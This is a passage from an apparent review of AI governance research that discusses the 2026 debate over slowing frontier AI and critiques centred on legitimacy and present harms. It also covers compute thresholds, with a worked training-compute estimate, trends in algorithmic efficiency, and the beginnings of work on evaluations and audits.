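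Their questions about hardware and security are much more detailed than Dafoe's. Where he asked whether governments could close off assets such as compute, they ask how many AI chips inspectors could not quickly find, how long North Korea would need to make a chip comparable to a leading American one, and whether gaming hardware could train a dangerous model. They also ask how to protect *algorithmic secrets*, the unpublished techniques that let a developer get more from the same chips. The 2025 agenda thus combines the political concerns of 2018 with the engineering questions of 2024, and they consider Reuel and colleagues' catalogue one of the two earlier works most similar to their own.

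### The debate on slowing down in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its first 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They said the world lacked such tools, Fortune (2026) reported.

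This request is close to the weaker of MIRI's two claims. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz likewise reads the request as preparation for future coordination, not a call to slow down immediately. The similarity does not show that the signatories took the idea from MIRI or would support an off switch. A tool for adjusting the pace of development could be much less powerful than one that can stop it worldwide for decades.

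The companies' situation also resembled Dafoe's account of a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. The American government was also intervening more. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. These interventions fit Barnett and Scher's prediction that light-touch regulation would not last, although they fall far short of a national project.

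In September, Amodei called on developers to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up, and said that progress would still seem fast. He proposed three steps, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

- Companies would accept outside evaluators who work inside them.
- Democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together.
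- The United States would coordinate with China on safety but keep its export controls.

Some questioned the motives behind such appeals. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in its headline that China had called the appeals a "Cold War tactic". An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), asked whether the companies wanted a safety pause or a strategic retreat. The companies' motives help predict whether they will keep their promises, but not whether a slowdown would reduce the danger.

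Amodei gave more detail on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and independent tests and let regulators block unsafe models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model while continuing smaller internal research. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, argued that slowing down was not enough.

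| Proposal or action | What would stop or wait | How long |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI team's halt | Dangerous AI development and use worldwide | Until people have good reason to expect no catastrophe, perhaps decades |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | Superintelligent AI | Permanently |
| Amodei's waiting period in law | Use of a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if an agency decides |
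| Amodei's capability thresholds in law | Training or release of models whose safety has not kept up | Until safety catches up |
| Anthropic's training delay | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's voluntary waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

Amodei still rejects a halt. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But his thresholds could lead to a long halt if safety research failed to catch up. According to Diario TI, he did not propose values for them, so it is not yet clear how strict they would be.

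Critics who want a complete stop consider these measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but after reading about the 14-day wait he changed the 50 to 85. Over six generations of models, his illustrative number, the waits would total 84 days. That is negligible if alignment takes decades, as Barnett and Scher think it may, but even a few weeks per model could help if developers mostly need time for tests and repairs they already know how to do.

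Whether the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead over China, and Barnett and Scher had asked how large that lead was. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China about six to seven months behind, and estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would also give them less to learn from, so ChinaTalk concluded that limits on American companies would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This supports a modest American slowdown without a prior agreement with China, but it gives little support to the United States halting alone for decades, because its lead is only a matter of months.

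## The case for putting legitimacy, power and present harms first

A halt, waiting period or capability threshold for AI would bind billions of people who had no part in designing it. Some scholars of politics and law therefore start by asking who makes the rules, what gives them the right to make them, and who gains or loses. Other researchers start with the people automated systems have already harmed. Both groups can justify their questions without forecasting transformative AI.

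### Who makes global rules, and why

Tallberg and colleagues, who work in political science and law, argue in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that scholars had studied national policy and particular uses of AI much more than global rules. They cite a Council of Europe inventory, which lists 166 regulatory initiatives launched by international organisations between 2015 and 2021 and 154 launched by national authorities. These totals don't measure how much the initiatives mattered, since a non-binding recommendation counts the same as a law.

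The empirical half of Tallberg and colleagues' agenda starts by describing the rules that govern AI. Lawyers can reinterpret existing law, for example by applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons. States can amend old treaties, as they did in 2015 when they added provisions on automated vehicles to a 1968 road traffic convention, or write new rules, such as the EU's AI Act. Tallberg and colleagues call this web of overlapping rules and institutions, which has no clear centre, a *regime complex*. It encourages *forum shopping*, in which a state or company takes its case to whichever body it expects to be most sympathetic.

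They then want researchers to explain why the rules took this form, and suggest looking at power, shared interests and ideas. Each could help explain the AI Act. The EU may be using the size of its market to make its standard global, as it did with data protection. States may want common rules because each fears losing business to the country with the loosest ones. Civil society groups may have persuaded officials to care more about fundamental rights. Anyone who wants to repeat what the EU did needs to know which explanation is right, because a small country could run a similar persuasion campaign without having a market of 450 million people.

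Researchers need to find out separately what each company or campaign group wants, whether it is allowed to take part in making the rules, whether it does take part, and whether the rules change as a result. Earlier research suggests that taking part depends largely on money. An international body could invite everyone to a consultation and still hear mostly from companies with full-time lobbyists.

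The article's closing list of tasks omits measuring whether a rule reduces accidents or misuse. A global standard could come out of an exemplary process and still prevent neither. Barnard and Robertson's questions about the track records of existing rules would help fill this gap.

### Justice and democracy

In the normative half, Tallberg and colleagues consider what global AI governance should be like. They concentrate on two ideals, justice and democracy, and apply each to how people make decisions and to the results.

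| | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice: who owes what to whom | Do AI systems treat like cases alike? | Who should share the gains and losses from AI, and why? |
| Democracy: who has power over whom | Have the people a rule affects had a say in it? | Do the rule-makers answer to the public? |

Proponents of this view think scholars have neglected who gains and loses from AI, and how much say the public has in the rules. Some recruitment algorithms, for instance, have systematically favoured men. Even if a developer removed that bias completely, the software might replace thousands of recruiters. They would bear much of the loss while other people took the profits, and research that examined only bias would not account for this.

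*Legitimacy*, the right to make rules for others, is separate from what the rules contain. Google and the EU have both stated that AI should not reinforce biases. Voters have at least indirect influence over the EU, whereas Google answers mainly to its shareholders, so the same statement may carry different authority from each. In an earlier article, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence: Some Normative Concerns*, Erman and Furendal (2022), two of Tallberg's co-authors, noted that AI development was largely subject to non-binding ethics guidelines written by transnational bodies. Companies can sign such guidelines while resisting binding law, which critics call *ethics washing*.

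### From democratic values to government tasks

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, goes further towards practical recommendations. It starts from the premise that technology ought to advance human flourishing. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues argue that flourishing requires autonomy, which in turn requires both democratic government and enough economic security for people to use their freedom.

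They therefore criticise existing AI policy for protecting mainly *negative liberties*, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. They want equal protection for *positive liberties*, such as voting and helping to shape the rules of one's community. They also distinguish two kinds of risk. A program that advises judges on bail may reproduce racial bias in its training data, which is a *capabilities risk*. If judges come to rely on it so heavily that the public loses faith in the courts, that is an *interaction risk*, which removing the bias would not fix.

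Allen and colleagues derive six tasks for governments:

| Task | Example of what they recommend |
|---|---|
| Reduce harm from making and using AI | Give existing agencies staff who understand AI |
| Detect and control new capabilities | License laboratories that expect to produce them |
| Block bad actors | Develop tools that authenticate content |
| Steer AI towards public goods | Fund research that companies have little reason to pay for |
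| Train and recruit people | Include someone trained in ethics on every public-sector AI team |
| Strengthen democratic control | Adopt ranked-choice or approval voting |

The last of the six tasks is the most distinctive. It rests on the argument that moving power from companies to public agencies achieves little if the public cannot control the agencies. But the case for ranked-choice voting depends on many things besides AI, and the tasks are not listed in order of priority.

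Allen and colleagues face a harder problem with non-democratic states. They want their ideas to inform a shared global vocabulary, but acknowledge that their claim about democracy is "problematic" for those states. A government that rejects the claim could still sign an agreement on dangerous AI for its own reasons. Dafoe looks for plans that suit the interests of powerful actors. This approach works better with such governments, although it may produce agreements that leave their citizens without a voice.

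### The effects of systems already in use

The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain in 2018, the year Dafoe published his agenda. Research on present harms therefore developed alongside the field he described, rather than as a later, more practical stage of it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025–28* (2025) asks whether AI systems work, whether they work in places such as hospitals and schools, and whether they work for everyone. The institute says that in many cases nobody has enough evidence to tell. Few evaluations are public, and public services often rely too much on what the industry tells them. The institute plans to study how AI changes health care, education, justice and welfare, develop ways to measure those effects, and find out where the public would rather not have AI at all.

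Tallberg and colleagues mention two cases of harm to people who received state benefits. An algorithm led authorities in the Netherlands to mistakenly demand repayment of child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. The Dutch government eventually resigned. Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for people who had been overpaid social security, and the government later had to withdraw 400,000 wrongful debts.

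Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude method that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months without any, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those spent on benefits. A claimant with a few old payslips could have caught the error, but a test of frontier models could not have, because Robodebt did not use one.

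### Power, evidence and consent

These cases support one part of the argument for putting present harms first, which is that the people affected can supply evidence of faults that developers did not think to test for. But many people never learn that a computer helped to decide their case, and those who complain are not a random sample, so an evaluation is still needed to establish how common a fault is.

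Another part of the argument is that whoever sets the agenda defines the problem, and so narrows the range of remedies. If the main danger is a superhuman system, many of the relevant experts work for the companies that might build it, and the obvious remedies are tests, security and control of chips. Those companies are poor advisers if the main danger is instead that a few companies have too much power, for which the remedies include competition law and stronger trade unions.

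According to the Digital Government Hub's summary of *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute considers talk of artificial general intelligence and national competition a distraction from structural harms and market concentration. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise argues that the story of a global AI "arms race" has reshaped debates on competition and regulation, encouraged investment in data centres and drawn technology companies closer to governments.

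A claim about extreme risks can serve a company's interests and still be true, so this argument cannot show that those risks are small. It is a good reason to involve more people in deciding what to study. Researchers who study present harms should expect the same scrutiny. Allen and colleagues disclose support from Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, among others, and the Nuffield Foundation's partners in setting up the Ada Lovelace Institute included techUK, a trade association. Involving professors and think tanks is also not the same as involving the public. The institute plans to involve people directly, which partly addresses this problem, but it admits that such methods need institutional backing and political support to succeed.

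The claim that rules without legitimacy do not last has the weakest support. Tallberg and colleagues treat legitimacy as important but do not test whether it affects how long rules last. President Biden was elected, yet his executive order ended when voters chose another president, while dictatorships have kept unpopular rules in force for decades. Researchers could compare rules written with and without wide public participation in similar industries, and see which ones people obeyed and which ones governments repealed.

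Dafoe's fear of robust totalitarianism suggests a better reason to study legitimacy early. If AI let dictators rule without willing soldiers, illegitimate regimes might last longer than ever, and it would be unwise to count on their collapse.

### Harms that leave no record

Starting from documented harm has a drawback if the worst harms have not happened yet, because they have no victims who could give evidence. Twenty years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through that period without one would still be about 82 per cent.

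Dafoe notes that accidents can teach companies and governments to be careful only if recoverable ones are likely enough to happen before an unrecoverable one. Australia could cancel the debts it had wrongly imposed, but extinction would be irreversible, and a dictatorship with complete surveillance might be too.

This is a decisive objection to studying only documented harms, but they are still worth studying even if extreme risks matter most, partly because they show how institutions behave when an automated system fails. A government that issues hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts before changing course may also be slow to act on warnings about something worse. But officials might take a threat to everyone more seriously than complaints from people on benefits.

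The other reason is that decisions about unprecedented dangers depend heavily on judgement. Past cases cannot settle Barnett and Scher's question about false alarms, because the answer depends partly on how much people are willing to give up for safety. Engineers have no special authority to decide how much that should be, so the lack of precedent makes it more important to ask who decides.

Allen and colleagues call the choice between present harms and existential risks a "false dichotomy" and treat it as a problem of organisation. They propose that existing agencies handle present harms while a new agency or task force watches for dangerous capabilities. Governments can do both, but an agency that can afford only one more machine-learning specialist still has to choose between examining welfare software and testing a frontier model, and a small research group faces the same choice. Allen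 and colleagues are also less even-handed than their proposal suggests, writing that people who worry about extreme risks have "taken cues from science fiction".

### Countries without an AI industry

The agendas raise quite different questions about a lower-income country that trains no advanced models, where ministries buy foreign AI systems, some workers label data for foreign companies, and others mine metals that go into chips.

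Dafoe asks how countries without leading AI developers could get a share of the gains. He asks whether AI companies would leave a country that taxed them to retrain workers who had lost their jobs, and whether states could agree on a global tax to prevent this. However, he also argues on safety grounds for keeping leading developers' methods from spreading, which could shut these countries out. In Barnett and Scher's scenario, a forbidden project might move to one of them, so the off switch has to cover these countries too.

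Tallberg and colleagues would ask whether a country had any influence over the rules for AI. They note that AI has a few rich producers and many scattered, poorer users, which affects how states bargain. Membership is another obstacle to influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected some AI governance institutions to include every state and others to admit only like-minded ones. Allen and colleagues also consider conditions in mines and data-labelling work, which a study of the finished system would miss.

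Suppose states negotiated a halt with the same obligations for everyone. A researcher worried about extinction would look for ways to cheat and might ask for more inspectors. A researcher worried about justice would notice that equal obligations leave unequal starting points in place, and might ask for guaranteed access to any medical AI the treaty still allowed. A researcher concerned with democracy might ask for money to send a country's delegates to the talks.

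These requests are compatible in principle, and the country might admit inspectors more readily if it had helped write the rules. But every extra party and demand could delay the treaty, and Barnett and Scher think a late halt would be useless. The right balance depends on how much time there is, which the two traditions disagree about.

### Where the traditions meet

The 2018 agenda focuses on extreme risks, but it also addresses many of these concerns. Dafoe expects AI to increase inequality, partly because it favours a few dominant firms and because income from capital is less evenly spread than income from work. He asks whether cryptography could let police search data for signs of crime without reading everyone's messages. He also considers how AI might strengthen democracy, for example by helping a voter promise to support a third party if 40 per cent of the electorate agreed to do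 the same.

Both traditions worry about the capture of institutions, but by different actors. Dafoe is most concerned about leaders who might use AI to take over a democracy, while Allen and colleagues want to protect lawmaking from technology companies. Guarding against one threat can worsen the other, because an agency powerful enough to control the largest companies would also be very useful to an aspiring dictator.

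The reasons for studying these subjects also differ. Dafoe says forms of government matter for extreme stakes because they will shape the American and Chinese governments and determine which global institutions are feasible. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers a wrongful decision about someone's benefits reason enough. Dafoe (2022) later argued for a broad field whose members work together, because lessons and policies in one part can help in another.

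Such cooperation is easiest if there is plenty of time. Dafoe considers his questions about domestic politics, including inequality and job losses, generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence arrives within ten years. A researcher who expects that has a reason to leave them to others. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that AI could advance dramatically within years or decades, but notes that experts disagree about whether general intelligence is achievable at all. It studies AI in schools, hospitals and welfare offices without waiting for them to agree.

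## Whether control of computing hardware can support governance

Developing a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt depends on governments finding those chips, and the EU's reporting rule depends on someone counting the operations they perform. But controls on advanced chips would not have prevented Robodebt, which used arithmetic that any office computer could do.

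### From an input to a target

In 2018 Dafoe was mostly interested in using compute to forecast AI progress. Among other things, he wanted researchers to predict the ratio of the compute used to train a system to the compute used to run it. If training takes far more, a developer that has just trained a system can run thousands of copies of it at once on the same hardware. That ratio has since become central to the dispute over whether governments can regulate AI through chips.

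Anderljung and Carlier's 2021 list covered the governance of compute in only four separate project ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) turned the subject into a research programme with its own list of open questions. Its 19 authors include Anderljung and Shahar Avin, whose scheme for supervising large users of compute was on the 2021 list. The growth of interest in compute therefore partly reflects the same few people developing their own idea. Five of the 19 worked at OpenAI, which rules on compute would affect.

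### Why chips are easier to govern than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four useful properties:

- *Detectability.* Amazon's cloud business had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A developer cannot easily hide a site like that, although it might try to build one underground or inside another industrial plant.
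- *Excludability.* Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold, because anyone who has a copy can make more. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- *Quantifiability.* An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Nobody can measure the talent of a research team so easily.
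- *Concentration.* One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It relies on lithography machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia has over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. American export controls exploit the same concentration.

Control of computing hardware lets a government act before a dangerous model exists. Once a developer has trained one, a thief can copy it. Running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, and if that copy designs a pathogen, the design can spread without further computing. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI would not be enough to prevent the most severe harms.

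"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) describes three ways governments could use compute. For *visibility*, a cloud provider would check the identity of a company that wanted to rent, say, 10,000 chips for three months, and report the job to a regulator. For *allocation*, governments could change who gets computing power, for example by subsidising defensive research so that it can compete for the same chips. For *enforcement*, the provider could refuse to start the company's job until it had submitted an audit. In a more speculative version, every chip would carry a digital licence and would slow down or stop working if a regulator did not renew it.

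Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures are desirable. Reports could leak trade secrets, and central control over chips carries the same risks of hijacking and abuse as Barnett and Scher's off switch. Sastry and colleagues suggest, among other safeguards, exempting small-scale computing and consumer hardware. This protects ordinary users as long as dangerous models need large clusters. If those models no longer need large clusters, a government will have to either give up the controls or extend them to hardware that millions of people own.

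### Thresholds and a worked calculation

A *training-compute threshold* is a number of training operations above which a developer has extra duties. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compare the two best-known ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected model weights and share the results of red-teaming.

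A common estimate of training compute is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, makes a good example. A comment on the LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives it 37 billion active parameters, the ones that do any work on a given token, and about 15 trillion training tokens. The estimate is then

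*C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴*

This is about a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would reach the European threshold if trained on about 45 trillion tokens, and the American one if trained on about 450 trillion.

Heim and Koessler also convert such numbers into amounts of hardware. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A cloud company would notice a customer using 5,000 of them. That customer would need about ten and a half weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, and longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed.

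The formula covers only *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers then improve the model through *post-training*, which includes practice on chosen tasks and feedback from people. A recital in the AI Act counts the computation used in both stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because post-training usually added about 1 per cent to the computation and many companies repeat it on the same model. That simplification was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on post-training continuing to use relatively little computation.

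### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that governments never explained why they chose thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations rather than some other number. She concludes that the thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. The rules are also too vague about how to count operations, which leaves loopholes. When she wrote, no model in use had reached the American threshold, although models already in use could do harm.

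Hooker's best-known evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This shows that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but it is weaker evidence about training compute, which also depends on the amount of data. By the formula above, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training a 176-billion-parameter model on about 680 billion. Her point about data quality is a stronger objection to compute thresholds, because a developer with better data can reach the same performance with fewer operations.

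She recommends combining other measures of risk with a threshold that moves automatically, so that it always covers a certain percentile of the models released that year. A moving threshold would help regulators deal with the growing number of models that exceed fixed ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, too many for a regulator with a small staff to examine closely. However, a percentile ranks models only against one another, so if most of a year's models were dangerous, it would still exempt many of them.

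### How fast the required compute falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. A widely cited 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

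The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate includes post-training and follows the models that were most efficient for their time. It measures *catch-up* progress, or how little computing later developers need to match what others have already achieved. It may be too high if newer models were trained more heavily for the tests themselves. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computing from training to use.

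Other estimates mostly fall between these figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, thinks the required compute falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold, and that better data may explain most of the gains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale and found faster progress than earlier studies did, though their results were broadly consistent with those studies.

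The spread matters a great deal for policy. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The table shows how long the requirement would take to fall to the European threshold, and then to 10²² operations, about what one A100 could do in a year.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 4 years |
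| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.2 years |

These times hold only if the rate stays constant and applies to dangerous capabilities as much as to ordinary ones, which nobody has shown. They also leave out the limited memory of a single chip, which would lengthen them, and cheaper hardware, which would shorten them. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. At the lowest estimate of the rate, governments have most of a decade before that happens, and at the highest, a little over two years.

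Controls on chips might themselves slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test better algorithms. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team similarly concluded that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A limit on the size of a single training run would not affect most of those experiments. A limit on the total number of chips a company holds would slow algorithmic progress more, but would also hold back far more harmless work.

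### Compute spent on using a model

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by increasing *inference compute*, the compute used each time someone runs the model. For instance, the model can attempt a problem a thousand times and submit the best attempt. This lets a model below a training threshold perform like one above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that if a model that answers in one pass needs 10²⁶ training operations to gain a capability, one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts might need only 10²⁴. None of the threshold rules it surveys imposes a duty based on inference compute.

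OpenAI's GPT-5 showed that a leading developer could move away from ever-larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to stay on the earlier trend. The shift towards post-training weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training compute.

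GPT-5 may still have exceeded the thresholds. According to the LessWrong comment on DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times that model's training compute, or roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, GPT-5 would have had to use at most a thirtieth of GPT-4.5's compute to fall below the European threshold, while a third to a sixth would have been low enough for the American one. The finding does show that the model with the most training compute isn't always the one regulators should worry about most.

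*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that performance tends to level off as inference compute increases, so a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. Researchers can raise this limit, but doing so takes a lot of time.

A regulator could try to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms:

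*score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)*

If *a* and *b* were equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute would get the same score as a larger one by using a hundred times as much compute per answer. The right weights probably vary between tasks, because repeated attempts help most when correct answers are easy to recognise. Inference compute is also harder to report, because it depends on what each user does after release, whereas a developer trains the model before release and can report the total once.

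The computing used for inference, which means running a trained model, weakens thresholds based on training compute more than it weakens control of hardware. A company that serves millions of people still needs large data centres, and Sastry and colleagues cite a Google estimate that inference accounted for 60 per cent of the energy the company used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. A government that can limit access to data centres therefore keeps some control over large-scale use. It has much less control over a small group that runs a stolen or freely available model on a few dozen chips.

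### Filters and bans

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. Regulators can easily estimate training compute before a model exists, and a cloud company can confirm it without learning trade secrets. Models above the threshold are then examined more closely to determine what safety measures they need. Heim and Koessler think Hooker's essay overlooks this two-step process. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that compute should never be the only basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

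Using compute thresholds as a first filter is a good reply to the complaint that they cover harmless models, because the developers of those models lose only some time and money on tests. It works less well against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, since nobody examines a model that falls below them. Heim and Koessler leave some of those models to other laws. Specialised models are an obvious gap. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, although Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

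The filter argument does not apply when a government uses a threshold as a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them ban training runs above a set amount of total compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. DeepSeek-R1's pre-training would be illegal under the strictest limit. Two of the four set the ban at 10²⁷ and require a licence or monitoring only from 10²⁵, so under those proposals the same training run would be legal and need neither. The limits differ by a factor of up to a thousand, which suggests that the proposals rest on very different guesses about which models are dangerous.

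Supporters of compute governance also reply that the most capable systems will still need enormous clusters. Better algorithms make it cheaper to match an existing model, but a company that wants to lead can combine the same algorithms with more chips. Sastry and colleagues expect a small number of developers to stay ahead as long as extra compute keeps improving models, and governments can regulate those few through their hardware. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. GPT-5 is an exception, though perhaps a temporary one, since Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

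A compute threshold can serve two purposes, which call for different adjustments over time. A regulator who wants to watch the leading developers can raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one who wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of general use has to lower it whenever algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. The Commission first has to decide which purpose its threshold serves.

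If a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, controlling frontier AI only delays its spread. Epoch AI expects new frontier abilities to be widely available in less than a year, in models that run on a personal computer. That might be long enough to repair vulnerable software, but it is probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### What would settle how long the lever lasts

Control of hardware can prevent someone from training a dangerous model only while the training takes more compute than people can assemble unnoticed. Five measurements would narrow the uncertainty about how long that will be:

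- *The fall in compute for dangerous tasks.* Existing estimates use general tests of ability. Researchers could use private tests of, say, skill in cyberattacks, and retrain models with old and new methods on the same data. That would show how much of the saving comes from algorithms and how much from better data.
- *The exchange rate between training and inference.* Evaluators could give smaller models 10, 100 and 1,000 times their usual inference compute on the same tasks, and record where improvement stops.
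- *The smallest workable cluster.* Developers may learn to split a training run between many small sites, which would be harder to detect than one large data centre. Regulators need to know how much speed this costs.
- *The delay before others catch up.* Epoch AI's figure of less than a year covers abilities in general, and the delay for the most dangerous ones could be shorter or longer.
- *The effect of scarce compute on research.* If laboratories with few chips improve their algorithms almost as fast as those with many, controls on chips will not slow the decline in required compute.

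The fall in the compute needed for dangerous tasks probably matters most, because the estimates of general progress already imply anything from about two years to more than eight. Outsiders would struggle to measure this fall, since leading developers keep their training methods secret and dangerous tests are risky to publish. Governments could require developers to report confidentially the compute and data used for each major model, and have a public body repeat the estimate every year.

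## Whether evaluations, audits and safety cases can show that a system is safe

A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, but not how to examine them or what result is good enough. In 2018, Dafoe treated outside inspection of AI systems as an unsolved problem. Five years later, he and 20 co-authors described tests of AI models as critical infrastructure for governance.

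### From ethical principles to dangerous capabilities

The push for testable claims about AI safety began before ChatGPT. By 2020, more than 80 organisations working on AI, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published principles for developing it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that outsiders often could not tell whether a company followed its own principles. The paper compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, institutions and technical checks rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety. It called on developers to make *verifiable claims*, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test with evidence and argument. For example, "An outside team attacked this model for two weeks and found these eleven faults" is a verifiable claim, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to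 test.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) made ten recommendations covering institutions, software and hardware. These included rewards for people who find flaws, records that let investigators trace the cause of an accident, and precise measurement of the computing power used by a single project. The report recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and pay for outside audits, because AI auditing had no established methods yet. It also connected verification to Dafoe's argument about races between AI developers, since a developer that can check its rivals' precautions has less reason to cut corners itself.

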